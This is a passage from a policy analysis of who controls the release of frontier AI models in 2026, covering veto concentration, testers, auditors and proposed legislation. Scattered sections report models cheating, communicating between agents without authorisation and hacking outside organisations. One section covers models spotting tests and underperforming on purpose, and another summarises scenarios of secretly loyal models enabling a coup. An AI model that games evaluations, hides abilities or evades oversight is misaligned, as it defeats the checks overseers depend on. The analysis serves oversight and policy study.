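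The calculation also leaves out what defenders can do during the lag. AISI regards it as time for them to prepare, using the best closed models, before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Even a month can be very valuable. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mythos Preview does not account for the whole increase, since Mozilla had also become much better at directing such models, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

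Mozilla could do this only because it had the model. The government's 30-day review comes before partners get access, so it doesn't help a company like Mozilla unless officials share what they find. If the review delays partners by a month and an open-weight rival is released on schedule, defenders have a month less to prepare. Giving partners the model a month before the public helps defenders much more, although it costs the developer a similar amount in sales.

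A repair also protects people only after they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox security fixes. GLM-5.3 built them for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). A head start therefore protects a hospital less if it is slow to update its computers.

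### Earlier controls, or fewer

This suggests that controls should begin during training or internal use, and OpenAI's own investigation supports that. The company found that cheating and unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, so the problem was developing before the July tests. OpenAI has since promised stricter requirements on models' behaviour "throughout a model’s lifecycle". METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

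Training matters for open-weight models too. Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise. Training it differently could have permanently reduced the danger, which the two-week delay could only postpone.

Earlier control has its own drawbacks. Officials would have to supervise experiments before anyone knew what the resulting model could do, and most of those experiments would be harmless. A pause in training also slows a developer's research, so it could reduce the private lead as well as the public one. A review at release need not slow research. American rules about training would not bind Z.ai, just as American rules about release do not.

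The opposite conclusion is that release controls do more harm than good. Customers wait and the developer loses sales, while a rival may soon publish a comparable model that nobody can withdraw. The Blaze adds that a pause gives China more time to steal from American companies and perhaps overtake them, and that the only answer is to go faster. But the same article accepts that 30-day reviews would be right if Chinese progress depends on copying American models. The evidence is weakest on whether it does.

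This second conclusion is not enough to make its supporters' case, because release controls that could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack can still keep a dangerous closed model from millions of people while defenders work on their software. The complaint that controls hold defenders back is most convincing when the government has a model and defenders are still waiting for it. Officials could address much of that complaint by giving some partners access on the same day as the government, though officials would then have less time to help choose those partners.

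## How concentrated the decision is, and why that matters

A release control gives power to the people who operate it, whatever its effect on safety. For each of the main frontier models of 2026, company documents and news reports identify at most three people or bodies that clearly could have stopped the release.

### Who could have said no

| Release | Legal power to stop it | Practical power used by outsiders | Not publicly known | Clear count |
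|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | White House objected to 70 more partners | Whether Anthropic could have ignored the objection | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The same two people; Commerce Department, on disputed authority | Commerce forced a withdrawal | Who besides Lutnick made the decision | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's leadership; a board committee | White House obtained a limited preview | Who in the government cleared the launch | 3 |
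| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's leadership; a board committee | No public evidence | What part the government played | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (cancelled) | OpenAI's leadership; a board committee | No public evidence | Who inside OpenAI made the decision | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google's Launch Review forum | No public evidence | Whether Google waited for the government's review | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 weights | Z.ai | No public evidence | Whether Chinese officials had a say | 1 |

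Some of these counts are uncertain. "OpenAI's leadership" could mean two people or ten. If Anthropic's case for a model relied heavily on marginal risk, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust also had to approve.

The table leaves out powers that nobody used on the model in question. The Commerce Department reads export law as letting it send a letter about any American model. Since August, the European Commission has been able to block a model in the EU by urgent order if it provisionally finds a breach. Courts can act when somebody sues. Adding these bodies and the White House would bring the number for a model such as Astra to about six.

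People without a veto can still influence the decision. OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Under OpenAI's procedure, the company's leaders could still have gone ahead.

A company can also stop a whole line of models by itself. On 30 November, when Anthropic's shares had been trading for eleven days, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he called the training delay a proactive step rather than a response to a particular danger.

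The White House may be gaining a larger share of the power. In July it launched Gold Eagle, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws with private companies. One unnamed person told CNBC that the programme would put the White House in charge of which companies could use new models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, but an official told CNBC that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The June executive order, as quoted by Just Security, describes such a clearinghouse as "voluntary collaboration" on software flaws, so a power to choose customers would go well beyond it. One anonymous source is not enough evidence to add the White House to every row.

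The table includes nobody from an allied government. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos, but the EU lost it within days because of the Commerce order (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers until American systems were secure (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). So a government that can't stop a release may also lose the chance to inspect the model beforehand.

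### When one approval is enough

One argument for concentrating the decision is that a harmful release is more likely when many people can each decide separately. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everybody, and each acts only if they believe it will do good. Because their estimates differ, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and a larger group is more likely to include somebody who is far too optimistic.

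If each of *N* developers has an independent chance *p* of wrongly approving a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With five developers and a 10% chance of error each, the chance that all five decide correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases a dangerous model is about 41%.

In the paper's model, each person's estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error, and *p* is the chance that the error turns a negative value into a positive estimate. If the action's true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, *p* is about 16%. With four such people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%. The people in the model are neither greedy nor biased, but real developers also earn money from releasing AI models, which should make them too optimistic on average.

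The calculation assumes that one release is enough to do the damage. That is nearly true of open weights, but a developer can withdraw a hosted model, and Bostrom and colleagues say the problem is milder when people can undo the action. The calculation also assumes that everyone is deciding about the same thing. Five developers have five different models, so it fits best when several of them reach the same ability, such as finding flaws in banking software, at about the same time. It also understates the risk in one respect, because the three American companies' safety frameworks let them take account of what competitors have already released, so one developer's mistake can make the next release look less risky.

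One remedy needs no communication: each developer can demand a wider margin of safety when others could release the same thing. Bostrom and colleagues calculate this margin for a case where the true values and the errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 1. A person acting alone should go ahead on any estimate above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two people and 1 with four. The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the related point that the unilateralist's curse isn't inherent to all agents. But a company that raises its threshold while its rivals don't will lose customers without preventing the release.

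Another remedy is a majority vote. If the five developers voted and obeyed the result, a dangerous model would be released only if at least three of them wrongly judged it safe, and the chance of release would fall from 41% to just under 1%. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend experiments on recombinant DNA until they could discuss the dangers. They lifted the moratorium after a conference at Asilomar the following February. AI companies would face a legal obstacle to such a vote, since customers have already sued four of them for allegedly coordinating a slowdown.

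A vote among developers would also leave out almost everyone the model affects. It wouldn't even represent expert opinion, because experts who thought frontier models too dangerous to build would mostly not run companies that build them. Obeying national law doesn't fully solve the problem either, since the country with the most favourable view of a model can still allow its release. A strict American rule, for example, wouldn't stop Z.ai from publishing its weights.

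History gives some reason to doubt that acting alone is usually harmful. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up their admission that many people who defied their contemporaries did a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember, and that past societies often discouraged independent action too strongly, so the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of it. The second reply does not apply well to AI companies, which have strong commercial reasons to release their models.

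### When one refusal is enough

Vetoes have the same problem in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution that the others think is right. If three reviewers must all approve a model, and each independently rejects 10% of safe models by mistake, together they block about 27% of safe models.

The table assumes that each reviewer makes each kind of mistake 10% of the time, independently of the others.

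| Approval needed from | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring two approvals out of three produces the fewest mistakes overall, but the two kinds of mistake may not be equally harmful. Reviewers can reconsider a model they wrongly blocked, but nobody can retrieve open weights once they are released. Wrongly blocking a model still does harm. In June OpenAI argued that keeping advanced tools from users, developers and defenders leaves critical infrastructure more vulnerable (NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026)). Amodei called his own six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as quoted in The Business Times'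 *‘Beyond our control’*.

All these figures change if people tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose everyone effectively shares one judgement on half of all models, perhaps because they rely on the same test, and judges the other half independently.

| Outcome | Independent | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five developers releases a dangerous model | 41% | 25% | 10% |
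| Three reviewers with vetoes block a safe model | 27% | 19% | 10% |
| All three reviewers miss a dangerous model | 0.1% | 5% | 10% |

Shared mistakes make the unilateralist's curse milder and lead reviewers to block fewer safe models, but they also remove most of the benefit of having several reviewers. In the middle column, adding a second and third reviewer only halves the number of dangerous models that get through, when independent reviewers would have caught nearly all of them. It still almost doubles the number of safe models blocked.

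There is some evidence that developers share blind spots. According to KTVU's list of incidents, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported between July and September that their models had hacked other organisations, mostly or entirely during tests. The four competitors had made similar mistakes, though in containing tests rather than in deciding whether to release a model. Meta blamed a misconfiguration during testing by an outside firm, Irregular. If several developers hired the same firm, one error there could affect them all.

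Officials can make the same mistake for a different reason. The NSA, the Commerce Department and the White House staff all answer to the president. Once he has made up his mind, approval from all three may be worth little more than approval from one.

### Favours, punishments and demands

Officials who can hold up a release can use that power for purposes unrelated to safety. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done something similar, but it objects to a president being able to use such a power alone and in secret.

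The best-documented abuse is the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, although it did not involve a release. A federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had punished the company for its public criticism by labeling it a supply-chain risk, but an appeals court let a parallel designation stand.

The government has since applied a similar policy to every supplier. Chatham House reports that a national security directive of 5 June required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Some policy experts saw the directive as a response to the dispute with Anthropic, but a rule that covers all suppliers is harder to call retaliation.

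The export-control order came a week later. Rozenshtein called it a "standardless" letter based partly on personality conflicts, but nobody has produced evidence that Commerce acted because Anthropic had criticised the government.

The documented favouritism is by nationality. When Commerce let some organisations have Mythos 5 in June, all of them were American. Partisan or personal favouritism in releases remains hypothetical. Besides its example of one political party getting early access, the Center for American Progress imagines a president who blocks one company's model but allows one from a rival in which his family has invested. It cites no real case, and outsiders would struggle to recognise one while the criteria are secret.

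The NSA has a possible conflict of interest. Its director decides which models count as covered, and Anthropic engineers reportedly help the agency use Mythos in hacking operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House. An agency that breaks into foreign computers could have a reason to delay a model that would help everyone secure them. No public evidence suggests that the NSA has done so.

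Officials could also demand changes to what a model tells its users. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, warned of this in May, before Trump signed the order. He argued that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract almost any concession. It might first ask for protection against hacking, and a later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. He cites China, where algorithm registration began as a light requirement after launch. Over time, he writes, regulators came to withhold approval until they were satisfied that a model fitted "core socialist values".

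There is no documented case of US officials demanding political changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. The conditions Anthropic disclosed for Fable 5 covered early access, help with testing and computing power. President Trump's order against "woke AI" applies to the models that federal agencies buy. He has also tried to influence the words companies use, announcing in November that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking process and might face a First Amendment challenge.

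American courts therefore make Loesel's scenario less likely than it was in China. But a court can help only if someone brings a case, and a company waiting for clearance may prefer to retrain its model quietly. The company's customers would have no obvious way to learn why the model's answers had changed.

### Keeping the best model, or keeping others out

A company could abuse this decision by keeping a powerful model for its own use. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group might seize a country this way. People who take power by force have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the country running, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do this work better than human experts would make those soldiers and officials much less necessary.

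The paper describes three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Someone inside a developer could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and that loyalty might survive in later models that an army or ministry adopts. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design and political strategy. The group might be a company's executives, a head of state and his staff, or both working together.

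Release decisions mainly affect who has exclusive access to a model. A developer that holds back its best model can use it to pull further ahead. A government that receives a model before anyone else can also use it before others can. Measures that keep a dangerous model away from criminals can therefore increase the power of those who still have it. Publishing the weights would end the exclusivity but also give criminals the model, so giving several independent organisations access is a more promising compromise.

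No company is known to have attempted anything like a coup, and the scenario depends on AI systems that can replace many capable people. But developers have begun to restrict some internal use of their models. Anthropic said in November that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, and Amodei urged Congress to require the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic introduced its rule to keep AI from improving itself without human involvement. The rule would also slow a company that was trying to pull far ahead in secret, although outsiders have to trust the company to follow it.

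A more ordinary abuse is to use safety rules to shut out smaller rivals. The main American example is the White House's unpublished review framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials discussed it with large companies but generally left out smaller and open-source developers. If preparing for a review took ten people three months, a company with thousands of employees would hardly notice, but one with forty would lose a quarter of its staff for that time.

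There is no public evidence that the large companies asked for this secrecy, so it is better described as an advantage officials gave them than as an abuse by the companies. Its practical effect is unclear, because few small developers build models that could cross the hacking threshold and the framework reportedly exempts open-source models. Small developers' disadvantage would become serious if large customers insisted on models that had been through the government's review. Rules need not favour incumbents, though. California, for example, reserves its strictest duties for the largest companies.

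### The case for few hands

Central control is fast. On 12 June, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to take two models offline within about a day. A vote among many parties could have taken weeks. Officials may also know things they can't share with a large group, such as which power company a foreign intelligence service is preparing to attack.

The government decided quickly in June, then abandoned the whole order within three weeks. Chatham House argues that such volatility confuses markets, and that excluding foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis. The need for speed justifies letting one official impose a short restriction, but that official has more time to consult others before extending it.

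Defenders of government control can also point out that voters elect the president but not Amodei or OpenAI's Sam Altman. Amodei partly agrees. In a June passage that Rozenshtein quotes, he wrote that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". On 30 November he went further and asked for the government to have the power to temporarily halt the development of advanced systems.

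An election is weak support for this use of power, though. Trump campaigned on repealing President Biden's AI order, which had only required developers to report to the government. Democrats then won sweeping victories in the November midterms amid growing public concern about AI, so members of Congress can claim a mandate too. Voters also can't hold an official responsible for a release decision if they don't know who made it or why.

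The last argument is that a few developers are easier to supervise than many. Inspectors can get to know three companies far better than thirty. Having fewer developers also means fewer chances for someone to misjudge a dangerous model. In the earlier example, cutting the number of developers from five to one reduces the chance of a wrong release from 41% to 10%.

But a sole developer would have the exclusive access that Davidson and his colleagues fear, and inspectors would have no competing model to compare with the developer's. The government might also hesitate to punish its only supplier. The American military kept using Claude in the Iran war after Hegseth declared its maker a security risk, even though other suppliers were available.

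## Independent testers and auditors

Developers supplied most of the evidence behind the release decisions of 2026. OpenAI's own tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra might be a critical hacking risk, and Anthropic ran the comparisons it used to dispute the case against Fable 5. Government institutes and non-profit groups also test models before release, and six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. None of these outsiders can stop a release, so their influence depends on what a developer shows them, how long they have to examine it, and who reads their findings.

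### Testing, auditing and deciding

A tester measures what a model does, for example by giving it a copy of a bank's network and seeing whether it breaks in. An auditor examines the company, reading its records and questioning its staff to check whether its safeguards exist and work as claimed. Whoever decides on the release has to weigh these findings against the model's benefits.

Testing and auditing can produce results that seem to conflict. Suppose testers find that a new model from Larkfield, a fictional developer, can hack into banks, while auditors find that Larkfield followed its safety framework exactly. Both can be right if the framework has no rule about hacking. Larkfield would still have to decide whether to release the model.

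The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise, but warns that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are "notoriously difficult" to build. Auditors who check whether a company followed a rule avoid some of this difficulty, because it is easier to prove that a company kept no log than that a model lacks an ability. But if the rule is weak, a company can pass the audit by meeting a low standard.

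### Who tests the models

The main American tester is CAISI, the Commerce Department body that began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with CAISI since 2024, and in May 2026 CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after public release, sometimes in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models still unreleased. In the announcement, CAISI referred to "voluntary product improvements" and did not mention a minimum testing period or a right to publish the results.

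CAISI's position is insecure. Congress has never formally authorised it, though a draft House bill in June would have done so and allowed it $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that one director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job after four days. White House officials had reportedly been worried about his links to Anthropic.

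The White House has since moved closer to the testers. In October it was planning to bring in three senior CAISI officials, according to The Information, as cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. An official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This could get their findings to decision-makers faster, but it could also make testers reluctant to report a danger in a model the White House wants released, or to clear one it wants stopped.

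CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, also writes guidance for other testers. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comments on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could already do.

AISI, the British institute, also relies on developers' consent. Microsoft announced an agreement with it in May, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. But an American company's consent may not be enough if the White House asks companies to keep their models from British testers for a while, as Reuters reported in September.

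METR, the non-profit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, is the best-known private tester in these events. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, put the cost of that inquiry at $400,000 in tokens and reported that OpenAI paid for the credits. METR still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, which is some evidence that the payment did not lead it to withhold unfavorable findings.

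| | CAISI | AISI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Agreements with five American developers; often models without full safeguards | Agreements with developers, including Microsoft | What a developer agrees to provide |
| Time before release | No minimum announced; the June order allows the government up to 30 days | No guaranteed period known | No guaranteed period known |
| Funding | US Commerce Department | British government | Non-profit; OpenAI paid for the credits in the Hugging Face inquiry |
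| Publication | Some results; no general right announced | Some results | Published its Hugging Face findings |
| Power to stop a release | None, though its parent department claims one under export law | None | None |

Emma Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argued in May that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. That is too strict if the people who receive the test results have power that the tester lacks. A chief executive can cancel a launch because of a CAISI finding, and the Commerce Department can cite one in an export order. But if the developer and the government both ignore a finding, the tester can only publish it, and the testing agreement may not allow that.

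### The test before Fable 5 returned

One outside test in 2026 can be linked to a specific release decision. CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards before it became available again on 1 July and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The public knows little else about the test. The government has not published its design, the number of attempts or the results, so the favourable verdict comes from the company that CAISI was testing. CAISI and AISI were more open about their July test of Kimi K3, publishing the number of software flaws they used and each side's scores.

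Without the number of attempts, readers can't judge Anthropic's claim that its new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. If testers try a technique 100 times and the filter blocks every attempt, they can be 95% confident only that the filter fails less than about 3% of the time. They would need about 300 attempts without a failure to support a claim of 99%. Even if a filter did block 99% of attempts, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic can reduce that chance by banning accounts that keep trying.

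It is hard to tell whether the test changed the decision. CAISI, which is part of Commerce, had apparently approved the new filter before Commerce lifted its controls, so the result probably helped. But if CAISI also thought highly of the old safeguards, its verdict alone cannot explain why Commerce blocked the old version and allowed the new one. Anthropic's other promises to the government may have mattered more.

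### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is more about auditing companies than testing models. President Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed it on 29 September 2026. The one-page text calls for four layers of control at each company, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. CNA lists the dates that the companies and the administration agreed on 3 December.

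| Layer | What it does | Date agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Controls inside the company | Monitor models for dangerous abilities and misalignment; keep them from breaking into other systems | Process announced by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults | Formed by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Checks the controls from outside | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
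| Independent board committee | Receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company acts on them | Companies "will aim" for a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

Companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they have to put minimum standards in place, so an auditor could sign a contract before knowing what it will have to check. Starting early could still help if the auditor's first job is to tell the company that its draft standards are too weak.

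The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding", and a company that misses a date or ignores its auditor faces no penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies how auditors should test. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree on a method with it. The signatories will meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could later become law.

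None of the four layers requires a company to hold back a model while it fixes a fault. The board committee must make sure someone deals with the fault, but the company could do that after release.

The accord also covers a different group of companies from the testing agreements. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, although Microsoft lets CAISI test its models. Meta and Nvidia signed it but were not among the five developers with testing agreements in May.

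### Evaluators inside the company

In September Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged to embed outside evaluators, who would work alongside their staff and could watch models during training and internal use. Before the attack on Hugging Face, an embedded evaluator might have seen the warning signs and asked why the tests were continuing, whereas a tester who receives only finished models would have had no chance to.

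OpenAI said on 9 October that it was completing contracts with outside assessors, which suggests the arrangement was not yet fully in place. Anthropic's progress is unclear. Embedded evaluators also need employees to talk to them, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have made employees less willing to do so.

Much depends on the evaluator's contract with the company. If the company can end the evaluator's access at any time and nothing can be published without its approval, the evaluator may still help it find mistakes, but outsiders will learn little. A stronger contract would let the evaluator report serious concerns to the board, and eventually to a public authority, without permission from the managers whose work is in question. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff also tend to become friends with them, so companies might rotate evaluators every year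 or two to keep them independent.

### Verifiers licensed by the government

Congress is considering a more formal system. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House in July by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would create independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies licensed by a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. Every "very large" developer would have to retain one. A developer is very large if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

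An applicant for an IVO licence would have to explain how it planned to assess developers and show that it was independent of the AI industry. Once a developer hired it, the IVO could ask for unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, but the IVO's report would have to describe any important limits on access. The report would cover internal use as well as release.

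The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any faults, and the IVO another seven to judge whether those fixes were enough. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report that. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy.

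An IVO could not block a model. If it found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary would decide whether to act.

The bill nevertheless gives IVOs part of the decision. Its standard for acceptable risk is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its danger of catastrophe. An engineer can measure how often a filter fails, but weighing a small chance of many deaths against better medical research requires a value judgement. Two competent IVOs could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model meets the standard.

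Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for managing frontier risks. He likes that it licenses assessors instead of writing into law detailed technical standards that could soon be out of date. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed the IVO idea, also supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Jim Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight will begin too late unless developers keep records as events happen and verification is truly independent.

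Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said his AI bills might be combined for a vote in December. The sponsors were still revising the bill on 1 December. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill would also override the state laws on outside audits of frontier developers if it passed.

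### Who pays the auditor

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by companies or by assessors they choose. This is overstated, since CAISI and AISI also evaluate models, but it does describe both the accord and the FRONTIER Act, under which the developer would choose its own auditor or IVO.

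Suppose an IVO earns $4 million a year in profit from Larkfield and expects to keep the contract for five more years, so the contract is worth $20 million to it. If a critical report makes Larkfield 50 percentage points more likely to hire someone else, writing that report costs the IVO $10 million on average.

Keeping quiet has a cost too, because the government could revoke the IVO's licence if the problem came to light. Suppose the chance of that is 10% and the IVO has three clients, each worth $20 million. Keeping quiet would then cost it $6 million on average (10% of $60 million), which is less than reporting the problem would cost. With ten such clients, the average cost of keeping quiet would rise to $20 million, and reporting would be cheaper. There are only a few very large developers, so an IVO is likely to have too few clients for reporting to be cheaper. A conscientious IVO might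 write the critical report anyway, but the system would be safer if doing so did not lose it money.

The threat of lawsuits could discourage IVOs from staying silent, but the bill mostly rules lawsuits out. It protects a licensed IVO from claims over a catastrophe unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations would take the job, since one mistake could bankrupt them. But the bill's immunity is so broad that losing the licence is the main penalty for bad work.

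The bill has separate rules for yearly third-party audits of whether a developer followed its safety framework. The developer may not make payment depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The bill mostly leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to later regulations. Neither approach stops a developer from replacing an assessor that criticizes it when the contract ends. A public body could prevent this by assigning assessors to companies and paying them from a levy on the industry. The Federation's proposed clearinghouse would be a step toward this, since it would provide accreditation and funding.

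Testers also depend on developers for access. METR needed OpenAI's records to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and CAISI needs developers to hand over unreleased models. A tester that publishes harsh findings may get less access next time. The FRONTIER Act would help IVOs, because a developer that refused them access could be fined up to $1 million a day, but it would not give METR or a university the same right to access.

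### When a model recognises the test

Even independent testers can get misleading results, because a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, such as an invented company with an odd name or a task that is too neat. It could refuse a dangerous request that it would accept from a real customer, or hide an ability by doing badly on purpose. A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, for example if the model attacks a simulated hospital because it has detected that the hospital is not real.

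Testers can make their scenarios more realistic and compare how a model acts when told it is being watched with how it acts when not told. Reading the model's reasoning can also help, but Astra's reasoning is reportedly much harder to read than its predecessor's, which would make this less useful. Testers can also compare test results with what the model does in ordinary work, but this requires records from real use. An embedded evaluator could see those records before release, but a tester with access only to the model could not.

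Car emissions tests had a similar problem. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official laboratory tests and cut emissions only during them. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do this, but an AI model could learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

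### The Boeing comparison

The best-known failure of delegated checking is the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before airlines can fly it, but it lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. The manufacturer has more engineers who understand the aircraft, just as an AI developer understands its model best.

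Boeing's 737 MAX had software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down in response to a reading from a single sensor. False readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. During development, Boeing had expanded the conditions in which MCAS could act, and in 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA staff about the change. A House committee's 2020 report on the crashes cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did checks for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure.

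Both problems could arise with AI. A tester who examines a model in March may know nothing about the tools that the developer connects to it in April. The rule requiring an IVO to report within seven days when a finding is no longer valid would help only if the IVO learned of the change. An assessor that needs a developer's business can also feel pressure even if the developer doesn't employ it.

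AI assessment differs from aircraft certification in several ways. Boeing's checkers were its own employees, while METR and the proposed IVOs are separate organisations. The FAA also had legal power to refuse certification, which no American agency has for AI models in general. It had decades of accident records and established methods for estimating how often a part would fail. AI assessors have no records or methods as good, so hiring more government engineers, which might have solved some of the FAA's problems, would not solve theirs.

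After the second crash, other countries' regulators grounded the MAX before the FAA did. China grounded it on 11 March 2019, the European regulator followed the next day, and the FAA acted on 13 March. The other regulators could act first because they had their own authority and experts. Britain has experts in AISI but no comparable power over a model's release.

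## Designing a lawful power to delay or withdraw a model

Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX under laws written for that purpose. In June 2026, American officials had no such law for AI, so the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline. LawAI, a legal research group, saw a serious problem in the government having to improvise with powers never designed for frontier AI, without due process for the company. It wanted Congress to fix this as soon as possible.

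A statute could give officials a clear power to delay or withdraw a model and set limits on that power. Congress would have to decide which models the power covers, who uses it, what they must prove and how long they have. It would also have to decide what happens if officials miss the deadline, which reasons they publish, how they protect secrets, who hears appeals and when an order expires. These choices depend on one another. For example, a strict standard of proof does little to protect a developer if no court can check whether officials met it.

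### Which models, who decides and what they must prove

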